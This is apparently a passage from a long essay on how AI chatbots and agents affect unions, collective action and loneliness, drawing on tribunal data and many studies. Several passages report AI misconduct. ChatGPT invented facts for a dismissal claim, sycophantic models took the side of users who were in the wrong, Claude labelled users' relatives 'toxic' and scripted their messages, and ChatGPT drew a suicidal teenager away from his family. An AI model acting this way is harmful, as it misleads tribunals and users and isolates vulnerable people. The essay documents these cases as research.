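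The larger difference is that AI responds directly to its user. Television could keep a worker away from her union's branch meeting, but she could not use it to find out why her pay was short. On the web she could find out if she reached the right page and understood it, or she might ask on a forum where somebody had the same employer. A chatbot can explain the shortfall and write to the payroll office for her, so she needs neither the meeting nor the forum. In Britain, broadband did least damage to organisations that served their members' own interests, such as unions. But AI can provide some of the services those organisations offer, so broadband's small effect on unions is not much reassurance. Brandtzaeg's AI individualist would need fewer people than Wellman's networked individual, who still needed a great many, even if she chose them herself.

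AI could make organising easier than VK or mobile phones did, because it does some of the work itself. It could draw up a rota for 300 cars in a minute and translate it for every driver. It is less clear that AI could also supply what Tufekci thinks quick protests lack. It could have summarised the debates in Gezi Park overnight, but the protesters would still have needed to agree that a summary, or a vote based on one, would bind them. If AI ran the car pool, people would also miss what they learn from running it themselves. That would matter more for people who have never acted together than for an established union, whose members already have rules for making decisions.

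People also use most chatbots in private, whereas a protest page on VK showed everyone how many others meant to come. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) explains that an event coordinates people far better when they see it together than when each sees it alone, because each then knows that the others know about it. In Granovetter's terms, a worker who will strike once half her colleagues do needs to see that half of them will. If a thousand warehouse workers each asked a chatbot about the same unpaid overtime on the same evening, perhaps only the company that runs the chatbot could notice.

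## 2022 to 2026: AI as adviser, colleague and competitor at work

In Australia, some workers have talked privately with chatbots and then filed claims with the Fair Work Commission, which leaves a public record. Until 2023 the tribunal normally received just over 30,000 applications a year, according to *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*, a briefing by the law firm Gadens. It received 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and 44,075 the following year. The Commission reported 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 52,800.

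Dismissals account for much of the growth. An Australian worker can claim that her dismissal was unfair, which usually requires at least six months in the job, or bring a general protections claim, alleging that her employer dismissed her for a reason the law forbids, such as making a complaint. General protections claims require no minimum length of service and have grown faster. The Fair Work Commission's *FWC Bulletin* (2025) reported 6,209 general protections dismissal claims in 2024–25, 27% above the five-year average, and 2,102 in the next three months, 57% above the three-year average.

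The tribunal's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, blames AI for most of this. In a speech to barristers, quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he called AI "the only reasonable inference". Hatcher (2026) explained in *President's statement* that dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the state of the labour market, but stopped doing so at about the time AI tools became popular. Tribunal staff also kept finding AI-generated language in the applications. According to Dynamic Business, Hatcher tried ChatGPT himself, telling it that he had lost his job and giving it a few facts. In under ten minutes he had an application and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story". ChatGPT suggested he might get between $15,000 and $40,000.

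The tribunal also commissioned consultants to survey 408 applicants and 211 respondents, who are mostly employers. About 40% of the applicants had used AI to prepare or manage their case, mostly ChatGPT and mostly the free version, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*. Tribunal members, who decide the cases, thought they saw signs of AI in 50% to 75% of their cases, but that figure includes use by either side.

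The workload has grown by about 70% in three years, so the increase makes up about 41% of today's applications. If 40% of applicants use AI, it could explain the whole increase only if practically none of them would have applied without it. But Hatcher says only that AI is the principal cause. That would require about half of the AI users to be people who would not otherwise have applied, which is plausible. The first jump, of nearly 10,000 applications, is harder to attribute to AI because it came in the year to June 2024, when chatbots were much worse at law than they are now and Parliament had recently rewritten parts of Australia's workplace law.

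Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) lists three ways the consultants found that AI increases the number of claims. It directs people who cannot claim unfair dismissal to general protections claims instead. It makes the forms less tiring and upsetting to complete, so fewer people give up before filing. It also gives people next steps and an estimate of their chances of winning, which makes them more willing to go ahead.

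Some of that confidence is misplaced. The consultants found that people who accept a chatbot's answers without checking them are more likely to bring weak claims and to expect too much money. It is unclear how many of the extra claims are weak, and much of what employers hear about this comes from firms with something to sell. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* repeats one employer's report of a nearly tenfold rise in contested dismissals, but a single report doesn't show how common such rises are. CFOtech Australia reports that Peninsula, which sells workplace advice to businesses, has circulated figures showing a 135% rise in general protections disputes that do not involve dismissal. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how many of those workers had a good case.

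Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for the tribunal has had to say so and explain how. They must also check that every fact and legal case in it is real, and they may not use a second AI tool for this. Witness statements must be in the witness's own words. Lawyers and other professional representatives must also link to every case they cite, which the tribunal only recommends for people representing themselves. The tribunal can disregard documents that break the rules, or dismiss the case. The rules may improve the claims people file, but AI has most of its influence earlier, when people decide whether to file.

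The surge also affects workers who bargain together. In Australia the same tribunal has to approve enterprise agreements, which are contracts covering a whole workplace. In a March 2026 email that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, the tribunal's general manager, Murray Furlong, told officials that the timeliness of approvals had "started to materially decline". Staff were processing only 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports budget cuts of about 11%, which will make the delays harder to reduce. A non-union worker who files a claim can therefore delay a pay rise for union members without either side knowing.

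### A remedy for one person and a rule for everyone

A worker who wins an unfair dismissal claim in Australia may get her job back or up to 26 weeks' pay, but her colleagues get nothing directly. If she lost her job after complaining about too few carers on each shift, the shifts may still be understaffed after she wins. A union could bargain for a minimum number of carers per shift, which would protect everyone working it.

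Workers also need a rule to enforce before they can claim. Suppose a company underpays 1,000 workers by $500 each. If 50 of them claim, it pays $25,000 and keeps $475,000. If AI makes claiming easier and 600 claim, it pays $300,000 and may decide to stop underpaying people. Individual claims can therefore make an existing law work much better. But if the company introduces AI software that scores workers every minute, and no law or contract forbids it, workers may have nothing to claim until someone gets a rule made. Many of the rules for AI at work do not exist yet.

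Sometimes one person's claim does help to make a rule. Gregory Baker, a Macquarie University academic, used AI to help him win the first ruling under a new law on casual employment. *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Baker learned from AI that the law might entitle him to a part-time position. His contract called him a casual, but the tribunal found that he was not one after looking at how both sides had behaved, including his regular pattern of work and his students' dependence on him. Other lecturers on similar contracts can now cite the ruling. However, each still has to bring a claim or persuade the university that the claim would succeed, and universities can rewrite their contracts. A union could instead bargain for permanent jobs for all of them at once.

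Many individual claims can also put pressure on a company, as a strike does, if someone coordinates them. DoorDash, an American delivery company, required its couriers to take disputes to private arbitration one by one instead of suing together. A law firm signed up more than 5,000 couriers and filed for all of them. DoorDash then faced about $9.5 million in filing fees before any hearings, and in 2020 a federal judge ordered it to go ahead with the arbitrations. AI could make such campaigns much cheaper to run. But the couriers had leverage because a law firm brought their claims together, and people who each consult a chatbot would still need someone to organise them.

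### What the claimants would have done otherwise

AI reduces union membership only if its users would otherwise have joined or stayed in a union. Many of Australia's new claimants would probably have done nothing without AI. The consultants found that AI leads people to persist with claims they would previously have abandoned, and people who give up on a form do not usually join a union. Only about one in eight Australian employees is a union member.

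Australian unions have about 1.6 million members, and the tribunal now receives roughly 20,000 more applications a year than it did before 2023. Even if every additional application came from somebody who would otherwise have joined or stayed in a union, unions would be losing the equivalent of only 1.3% of their members a year. However, the tribunal's figures leave out workers who never file a claim, such as one who asks a chatbot whether her employer can change her shifts and is satisfied with the answer. There may be many more workers like her than people who file.

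In a British survey, researchers from the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab questioned 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of those 1,428, about one in six, had asked a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The disputes were about faulty goods, deposits, neighbours and divorces as well as jobs.

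The chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, against 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% of them relied on AI alone. They were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a free advice charity, or to a legal helpline, but less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). So people seem to use chatbots alongside free help, and perhaps instead of some paid help. Union advice has features of both, since members pay every month but nothing extra when they ask for help. The published results don't show how many people had asked a union. People with serious disputes may also try every source they can, which would make AI look more like an addition to other help than it is.

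People also wanted comfort. Of the 77 who shared their conversations with the researchers, some said they were afraid of going to court or losing their job. One who feared dismissal wrote of feeling "a little lost and powerless". A good union representative also calms people down, and can tell them when colleagues are facing the same problem.

In Britain too, claims against employers rose by 39% in a year, and judges warned that AI was adding to their number and complexity (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*). The backlog of individual claims had reached a record 70,000 by September 2026, but tribunals were also closing 6% fewer cases (Young, 2026, *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*). County court claims, most of which have nothing to do with work, rose by 30% between late 2022 and late 2025. *One in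 six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (JUSTICE, 2026) notes that ChatGPT appeared at the start of that period, but that the recovery from Covid could also explain the rise.

### Asking AI before asking a colleague

People at work also ask AI things they used to ask each other. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI can stand in for a colleague. They had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spend a day developing product ideas, which judges then scored. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, and half had an AI assistant.

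Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone without it, and people alone with AI scored 0.37 higher. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI averaged only slightly more, at 0.39, but were the most likely to produce the very best ideas. AI also partly filled the role of a colleague from another department. Without it, technical staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with it both groups proposed a mixture. People using AI also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety.

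The experiment lasted a day and the researchers decided who worked with whom, so it shows that AI can replace a colleague's help, but not whether people let it do so when they have a choice. Hoffmann, Boysel, Nagle and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, followed volunteers who maintain free software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub gave its AI coding tool, Copilot, free to people who ran the most popular projects, so Hoffmann and colleagues could compare those just above the popularity cut-off with those just below it. Those with Copilot wrote more code and did less project management, partly because they worked more on their own.

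The effect looks smaller in ordinary offices. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) covered 7,137 workers at 66 companies, some of whom were randomly given Microsoft's office assistant, also called Copilot. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the study found no change in the amount or mix of work they did. That makes sense when only some people in an office have the tool, because a worker is still expected at the meetings her colleagues hold, even if AI can summarise them for her.

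In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Many said they now took questions to Claude first that they would once have taken to a colleague, and one estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior employee noticed that junior people came by less often, while others said their teams worked together much as before. These are people's own impressions, at a company unusually enthusiastic about AI. But employees like these could press an AI company to change course, and to do that they would need to know which colleagues share their doubts.

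None of these studies measured whether people became less willing to act together, and they concern questions about code or product ideas rather than complaints about pay. But conversations about work may lead to conversations about pay, so people who take their work questions to AI may have fewer of both. Ostrom's experiments give some reason for concern, since players cooperated far more after talking face to face. However, colleagues also talk at lunch, and someone who finishes her work sooner may have more time for that.

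The loss is easier to measure online. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT. Answers on Stack Overflow remain available to others with the same problem, while a reply from ChatGPT normally helps only the person who asked.

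### What a strike costs when AI can do the work

AI gives workers advice and companionship, but it can also help their employer manage without them. Suppose a strike costs a company $800,000 worth of output a day. If AI covers 60% of the lost output, the company loses only $320,000 a day. The strike would then have to last 25 days instead of 10 to do the same damage, and the strikers would go another 15 days without pay.

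The company also saves $300,000 a day by not paying the strikers, if they earn $150 a day each. After that saving, the strike cost it $500,000 a day before AI. With AI covering 60% of the output, the strike costs $20,000 a day, which reduces the financial pressure on the company by 96%. This leaves out the cost of running the AI. Slightly better AI would make the strike profitable for the company, at least until customers noticed a difference.

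But AI can do 60% of the tasks without producing 60% of the output. An insurer's AI might read claims and write letters, while the law requires a qualified employee to approve each payment. If the employees who approve payments strike, no customer gets any money. Automation may therefore concentrate leverage in a small group of workers instead of eliminating it, and everyone else benefits only if that group will strike for them.

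Strikes against earlier kinds of automation had mixed results. In August 1983 about 675,000 American telephone workers walked out for three weeks. Callers who needed an operator had to wait, but most people barely noticed, because machines already connected the calls they dialled themselves. The workers still won a pay rise. In Britain, Rupert Murdoch's company secretly prepared a computerised printing plant at Wapping, in east London. When about 6,000 newspaper workers went on strike in January 1986, the company dismissed them and carried on printing there. The strikers gave up after a year. Besides the machines, Murdoch needed journalists willing to cross the picket line, members of another union to run the plant, and police to keep the road open for his lorries.

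Workers who see automation coming can use their leverage while they still have it. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days. Their next contract raised pay by 62% over six years and limited new automated equipment. While it lasts, the contract protects the dockworkers' ability to close the ports again.

Over longer periods, computers and weaker unions have tended to go together. *The Capitalist Machine* (Kristal 2013) compared American industries between 1969 and 2007. Where computers spread, the share of income going to workers fell, and part of the effect came through falling union membership. This evidence is suggestive, because industries that bought computers may have differed in other ways, and American employers became much more hostile to unions during the same period.

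Engineers at AI companies have leverage over how those companies are run because they are hard to replace, but the better a company's AI gets at engineering, the less a walkout would disrupt its work.

### Workers with less in common

A union needs its members to want roughly the same thing. The political scientist Felipe Balcazar has argued that automation divides workers because it makes some more productive and replaces others. If AI tools let a senior designer take on twice as many clients, she has little reason to strike against those tools alongside a junior designer they have replaced.

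Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante described an economic version of this in *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality* (2001). Unions tend to narrow the gap between high and low wages. Suppose a union contract pays skilled workers $36 an hour and unskilled workers $26, when they could earn $34 and $20 elsewhere. Both groups gain from the union, though the unskilled gain more. If a new technology then leads other employers to offer skilled workers $42, they earn $6 an hour less by staying under the contract. They will want to leave or change the contract, and the unskilled workers cannot easily keep the union strong without them.

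AI might not divide people this way, because it sometimes helps the less skilled most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the best hardly changed. That could bring workers' wages and interests closer together, but it could also leave experienced agents wondering what their experience is worth. Workers often can't tell in advance whether AI will help or replace them, which gives them a reason to insure each other.

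Personalised pay divides workers even when they all do the same job. Delivery and taxi apps set pay by algorithm, often trip by trip. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal describes drivers who earn different amounts for much the same work and can't find out why. Suppose an app wants to cut the average pay of 1,000 couriers from $20 an hour to $19. If it cuts everyone's pay by $1, all 1,000 have the same grievance on the same day. If it instead cuts the hourly pay of 400 couriers by $4 and raises that of the other 600 by $1, it saves the same amount, but most couriers are better off. Those who lost pay may think they were unlucky or chose the wrong streets.

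In 2020, when Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, changed how it calculated pay, shoppers in an online group could not agree on whether they were earning less. More than 200 of them sent screenshots of their pay to a tool that Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT, had built with an organiser. The pooled figures showed that about 40% were earning at least 10% less, while many others had gained. No individual shopper could have learned this from her own payslips, even with an AI assistant.

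Couriers in New York got round the problem by choosing demands they shared however the algorithm treated each of them. Many restaurants would not let them use the toilet, thieves were stealing their electric bikes, and they could not tell what an hour's work would pay. Los Deliveristas Unidos organised around these complaints, and in 2021 the city council passed laws on toilets, tips and minimum pay. The app companies challenged the minimum in court and lost. It started at $17.96 an hour in late 2023 and had reached $21.44 by April 2025. The companies can still pay couriers different amounts above the minimum, but all couriers now have an interest in where it is set. The companies responded by limiting when couriers could work, which created a new complaint that again affected some much more than others.

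### What union membership figures can show

So far, official figures show no collapse in union density, the share of employees who belong to a union.

| Country | Earlier level | 2022 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.1% (1983) | 10.1% | 10.0% (2025) |
| United Kingdom | 32.4% (1995) | 22.3% | 22.0% (2024) |
| Australia | 41% (1992) | 12.5% | 13.1% (2024) |

Nearly all of the long decline in union density came before ChatGPT. In Australia, where AI seems to have changed workers' behaviour most visibly, density rose between 2022 and 2024, even as applications to the tribunal jumped. New laws that made bargaining easier may have helped unions, and without AI the rise might have been larger. The official survey is held every second August, so the 2024 figure also predates the growth in applications since then.

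Union members have not left suddenly in large numbers, which these figures would show, but the figures are too coarse to show a slow decline. The United States has about 14.7 million union members. If 1% of them left in a single year because of AI, union density would fall from 10.0% to 9.9%, the same drop as between 2023 and 2024, which nobody attributed to chatbots. The figures also do not show whether members go to meetings or still bring their problems to a representative.

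Comparing occupations would be more informative, because some took up AI much earlier than others. Programmers were among the first, but so few American programmers belonged to unions that membership could hardly fall. Teachers, civil servants and journalists would make a better test, since many of them use AI and belong to unions. They also have reason to fear that AI will take their work, which may be leading some to join unions while good advice from chatbots gives others a reason to leave. If the two effects cancelled out, the share of workers in unions would stay the same even though people who wanted the union to fight for their jobs had replaced members who wanted advice.

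## 2023 to 2026: AI as a source of company and personal advice

People often take a practical problem to a chatbot and end up telling it how they feel, as some of the British users with legal disputes did. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support from AI usually begins this way. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague she is writing to. The AI sympathises, and the next time she is upset she may go straight to it. She can therefore come to rely on AI for company without installing a companion app, which plays the part of a friend or partner.

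In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and most used general-purpose chatbots. Shi and colleagues cite an American survey in which about a quarter of AI users had used it for emotional support.

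Estimates of how many American teenagers turn to AI for support or companionship depend heavily on the question asked. The Pew Research Center found that 12% get emotional support or guidance from chatbots, according to *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey in which about three quarters had used an AI companion. Such conversations are still a small part of AI use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

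### Why acquaintances may go first

*AI Individualism* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2025), the chapter that introduced the concept, suggests that AI will affect weak ties more than strong ones. A chatbot lacks the affection and shared past that a close friend offers, but it can replace more of what an acquaintance provides, which is mostly information or small favours.

Acquaintances matter to collective action. Granovetter found in the 1970s that people who heard about a job through someone they knew had usually heard from a person they saw only occasionally or rarely. Close friends tend to know the same people and news, while acquaintances connect separate circles. He thought acquaintances also helped a neighbourhood defend itself. Residents of Boston's West End had close friends and relatives nearby, but they failed to stop the city from demolishing the area in the late 1950s. Granovetter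 suggested that too few acquaintances linked their circles, so people could not find out whether to trust a leader from outside their own. Herbert Gans, the sociologist whose study of the West End he relied on, disputed this explanation. If Granovetter was right, AI could make it harder for people to organise even if it left their closest friendships intact.

Help from acquaintances also creates obligations. A woman who borrows a neighbour's ladder will probably take in his parcels when he is away, and a tenants' group can start from such favours. If she gets all her help from a chatbot, nobody owes her a favour. In Brandtzaeg's terms, she would have plenty of AI capital but little of the social capital needed to get people to a meeting about the rent.

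Brandtzaeg also values human relationships because people disagree with us and make demands that we cannot customise away. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) questioned 169 British and American users who had given a chatbot lasting instructions or built their own character. Their reasons included better practical help, comfort and having the AI act as an extension of themselves. Some wanted it to push back, but a user who asks for disagreement can switch it off. Many felt customising gave them more freedom and control. Skjuve and colleagues warn that this may be "pseudo-autonomy", because the company still decides what users can change.

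AI individualism in this strong form seems unusual so far. Of the 1,071 people who started the survey, all with some experience of such AI, 80% could not say they had customised a companion in a lasting way. *Emerging AI individualism* (2025) reports that most of the 166 Norwegian high school students in its sample did not yet use social AI regularly.

*AIndividualism and Algorithmic Collectivism* (2026) argues that AI also produces new group identities and new ways to act together. There is at least one good example, from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model to which many ChatGPT users had become attached. They complained together online, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. These users had found one another through their attachment to an AI, though they were asking for its return.

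### Trials of chatbots as company

In the short term, an AI companion can relieve loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to one helped about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. Most people would probably rather see a friend, though.

Longer trials are less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on participants' loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

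*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chatted longest each day were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialised less, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chosen to chat more. The random assignment of conversation type avoids this problem, and personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

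Shi and colleagues report another result from this trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had held personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those who had discussed impersonal topics. Five minutes a day with an ordinary chatbot was enough to shift stated preferences, though people who say they prefer AI may still phone a friend when something goes wrong.

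Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether an AI's warmth makes people attached to it. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity that produces friendly behaviour. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

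After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were keener to have AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was nearly that warm. After a month, warmth had no detectable effect on people's loneliness or social connections. The researchers also assigned topics at random, and people who discussed their personal lives ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British policy debates.

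In the newest trial, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Between May and July 2026, about half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for only one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services.

Those who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 46th. They also met more people in person, and did not work noticeably longer or shorter hours. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. When Zhao and colleagues asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned asking people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, they had asked relatives for recipes and discussed ideas with colleagues.

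This is the best evidence so far for the first step in Brandtzaeg's argument, because it suggests that practical uses of AI can displace contact with people. It does not show that contact with acquaintances falls most, since participants turned to family and friends as well as colleagues. The result may also be biased. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, and some may have made a special effort to see people. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

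Taking AI away for two weeks affected loneliness more clearly than making it warmer for four weeks. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues studied people who already used AI routinely, whereas Kirk and colleagues added a short daily conversation to people's lives. Loneliness fell more among participants with older ChatGPT accounts, which fits this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and followed them for much longer, an average of 12 months. In the final survey, those who relied more on chatbots for company spent less time with people in person, which mostly accounted for their lower well-being. But that survey measured both chatbot use and time with people, so the researchers cannot say which changed first. A user might have turned to the app after friends moved away. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users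 answered the final survey, and 108 of them had stopped using Character.AI, so the sample may also miss people who left the app and filled their time with something better.

### Flattery and quarrels

An organisation needs its members to keep working together after they quarrel. Two people who fall out over a rota may have to sit on the same committee next month, and if each has a chatbot that agrees with her, one of them may stop coming. Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree too readily with its user "sycophancy".

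*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute chosen, readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The models sided with that person 51% of the time.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, sycophantic replies reduced willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. It made no difference whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human, so labelling replies as AI-written would probably not help much.

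*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the flattering AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering AI about a problem felt less need to discuss it with anyone else.

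However, they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. This seems to conflict with the results on making amends, but the choice of comparison may explain part of the difference. In the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with a reply that took the other person's side, while the neutral AI in the later study took no side.

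*Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with chatbots will spread to how they treat each other. If so, a committee could become more quarrelsome even for members who never use AI. But flattery from chatbots could also help a movement grow. A worker whose chatbot agrees that her employer has treated her badly may be more willing to complain, and an organiser who hears about her grievance could try to involve her in the movement.

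### Handing decisions to AI

Some people let AI make personal decisions for them. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used an automated tool that summarises groups of conversations without showing researchers the originals. They looked for signs that a conversation might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values.

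Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though all three kinds of risk were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. A few users later regretted sending what it had written, including one who said "it wasn't me".

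Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

In one of Sharma and colleagues' invented examples, a person who wants to protect a forest from development is short of time and asks an AI to write her comment to the authorities. If the comment misstates her view, the AI has led her to act against her own values. But suppose the comment gets her view right, and she sends it without ever speaking to the neighbours who also want to save the forest. By Sharma and colleagues' definition nothing has gone wrong, since her beliefs are accurate and her action matches her values.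 AI advice can therefore make each user better informed and more effective without the neighbours ever meeting. Severe cases of the harm they define are probably too rare to weaken a union or a residents' group, but ordinary good advice is common enough that it might.

### People with nobody else to ask

Chatbots can greatly help people who have no one to talk to. Brandtzaeg calls them a possible lifeline for people who are isolated, overworked or far from others. A 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues covered about 1,000 students who used Replika, a companion app. It had no comparison group, but about 30 of the students (3%) said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

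*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, describes two other benefits. People who rehearse a difficult conversation with AI can be more confident when they have it with a person. AI may also help people who would face stigma if they sought mental health care. Both could bring new people into public life. A member who has never dared to speak at a branch meeting could practise her question with a chatbot first, and someone ashamed of her debts might learn from a chatbot that a tenants' group helps people like her.

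Isolated people also attend fewer meetings, so chatbots are less likely to keep them away from one. For a man who cannot leave his house, an evening talking to a chatbot is more likely to replace television than a union meeting, and unlike television, a chatbot can help him write to his councillor.

It is less clear that the loneliest people gain most. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that AI companions help people who already have a moderate number of social contacts. Brandtzaeg cites Stanford research in which people with few contacts who sought emotional support from chatbots reported lower well-being, though they may have been unhappier to begin with. In the worst cases, a chatbot can draw people away from those who could help. Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot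 had told him that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, while it had seen everything.

### Whether people still turn up

Denton and colleagues suggest that private comfort from AI could weaken public action. People have often grieved and raged together after a disaster or a mass layoff, which has pushed them to demand a response. If a factory closes and each worker talks it over with a chatbot, each may feel better and fewer may go to the town hall. Denton and colleagues present this as a risk but do not test it.

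None of the chatbot studies cited here measured whether people attended meetings, joined groups, volunteered or voted. Their results on loneliness and time with friends are a poor substitute, because friendship and group membership can change separately, as they did when broadband reached British homes. AI could reduce membership without making people lonelier.

A trial could measure these outcomes directly. Six months before a local election, researchers could randomly choose some people to stop using AI for company and personal advice. These participants would still use AI for work, since few people would give it up entirely for that long. A browser extension cannot easily distinguish personal conversations from work ones, so the researchers would need help from the chatbot companies or have to trust what participants told them.

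Researchers would do best to choose whole workplaces or streets instead of individuals, because someone who gives up her chatbot while her colleagues keep theirs may find that nobody wants to talk about a payslip over lunch. The researchers could then collect sign-in sheets from meetings and membership records from unions and clubs, and ask participants whether they had discussed a shared complaint with anyone.

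The trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people would normally attend a local meeting within six months, and 22% would if they stopped using AI for company. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group, and more if they chose whole workplaces instead of individuals. With 625 people in total, they could reliably detect only a rise of about 10 percentage points or more. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 for each week without AI. At that rate, paying 6,500 people for 26 weeks would cost nearly $6.8 million. Researchers could spend much less by adding questions about meetings and groups to trials they already plan to run, then combining the results. In the United States, they could also check state records of who voted, with participants' permission.

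## 2025 and 2026: whether a personal agent for everyone would balance power

Unlike the chatbots in those trials, which mostly talked, a personal agent can also act, for example by filing a claim or negotiating rent. It might therefore give its user some of the power that people could once get only by joining with others. Zuckerberg bases a theory of AI safety on this hope in his August 2026 essay. He argues that if everyone has a superintelligent agent, people will keep one another and their institutions in check, and nobody will need a single authority to keep AI safe.

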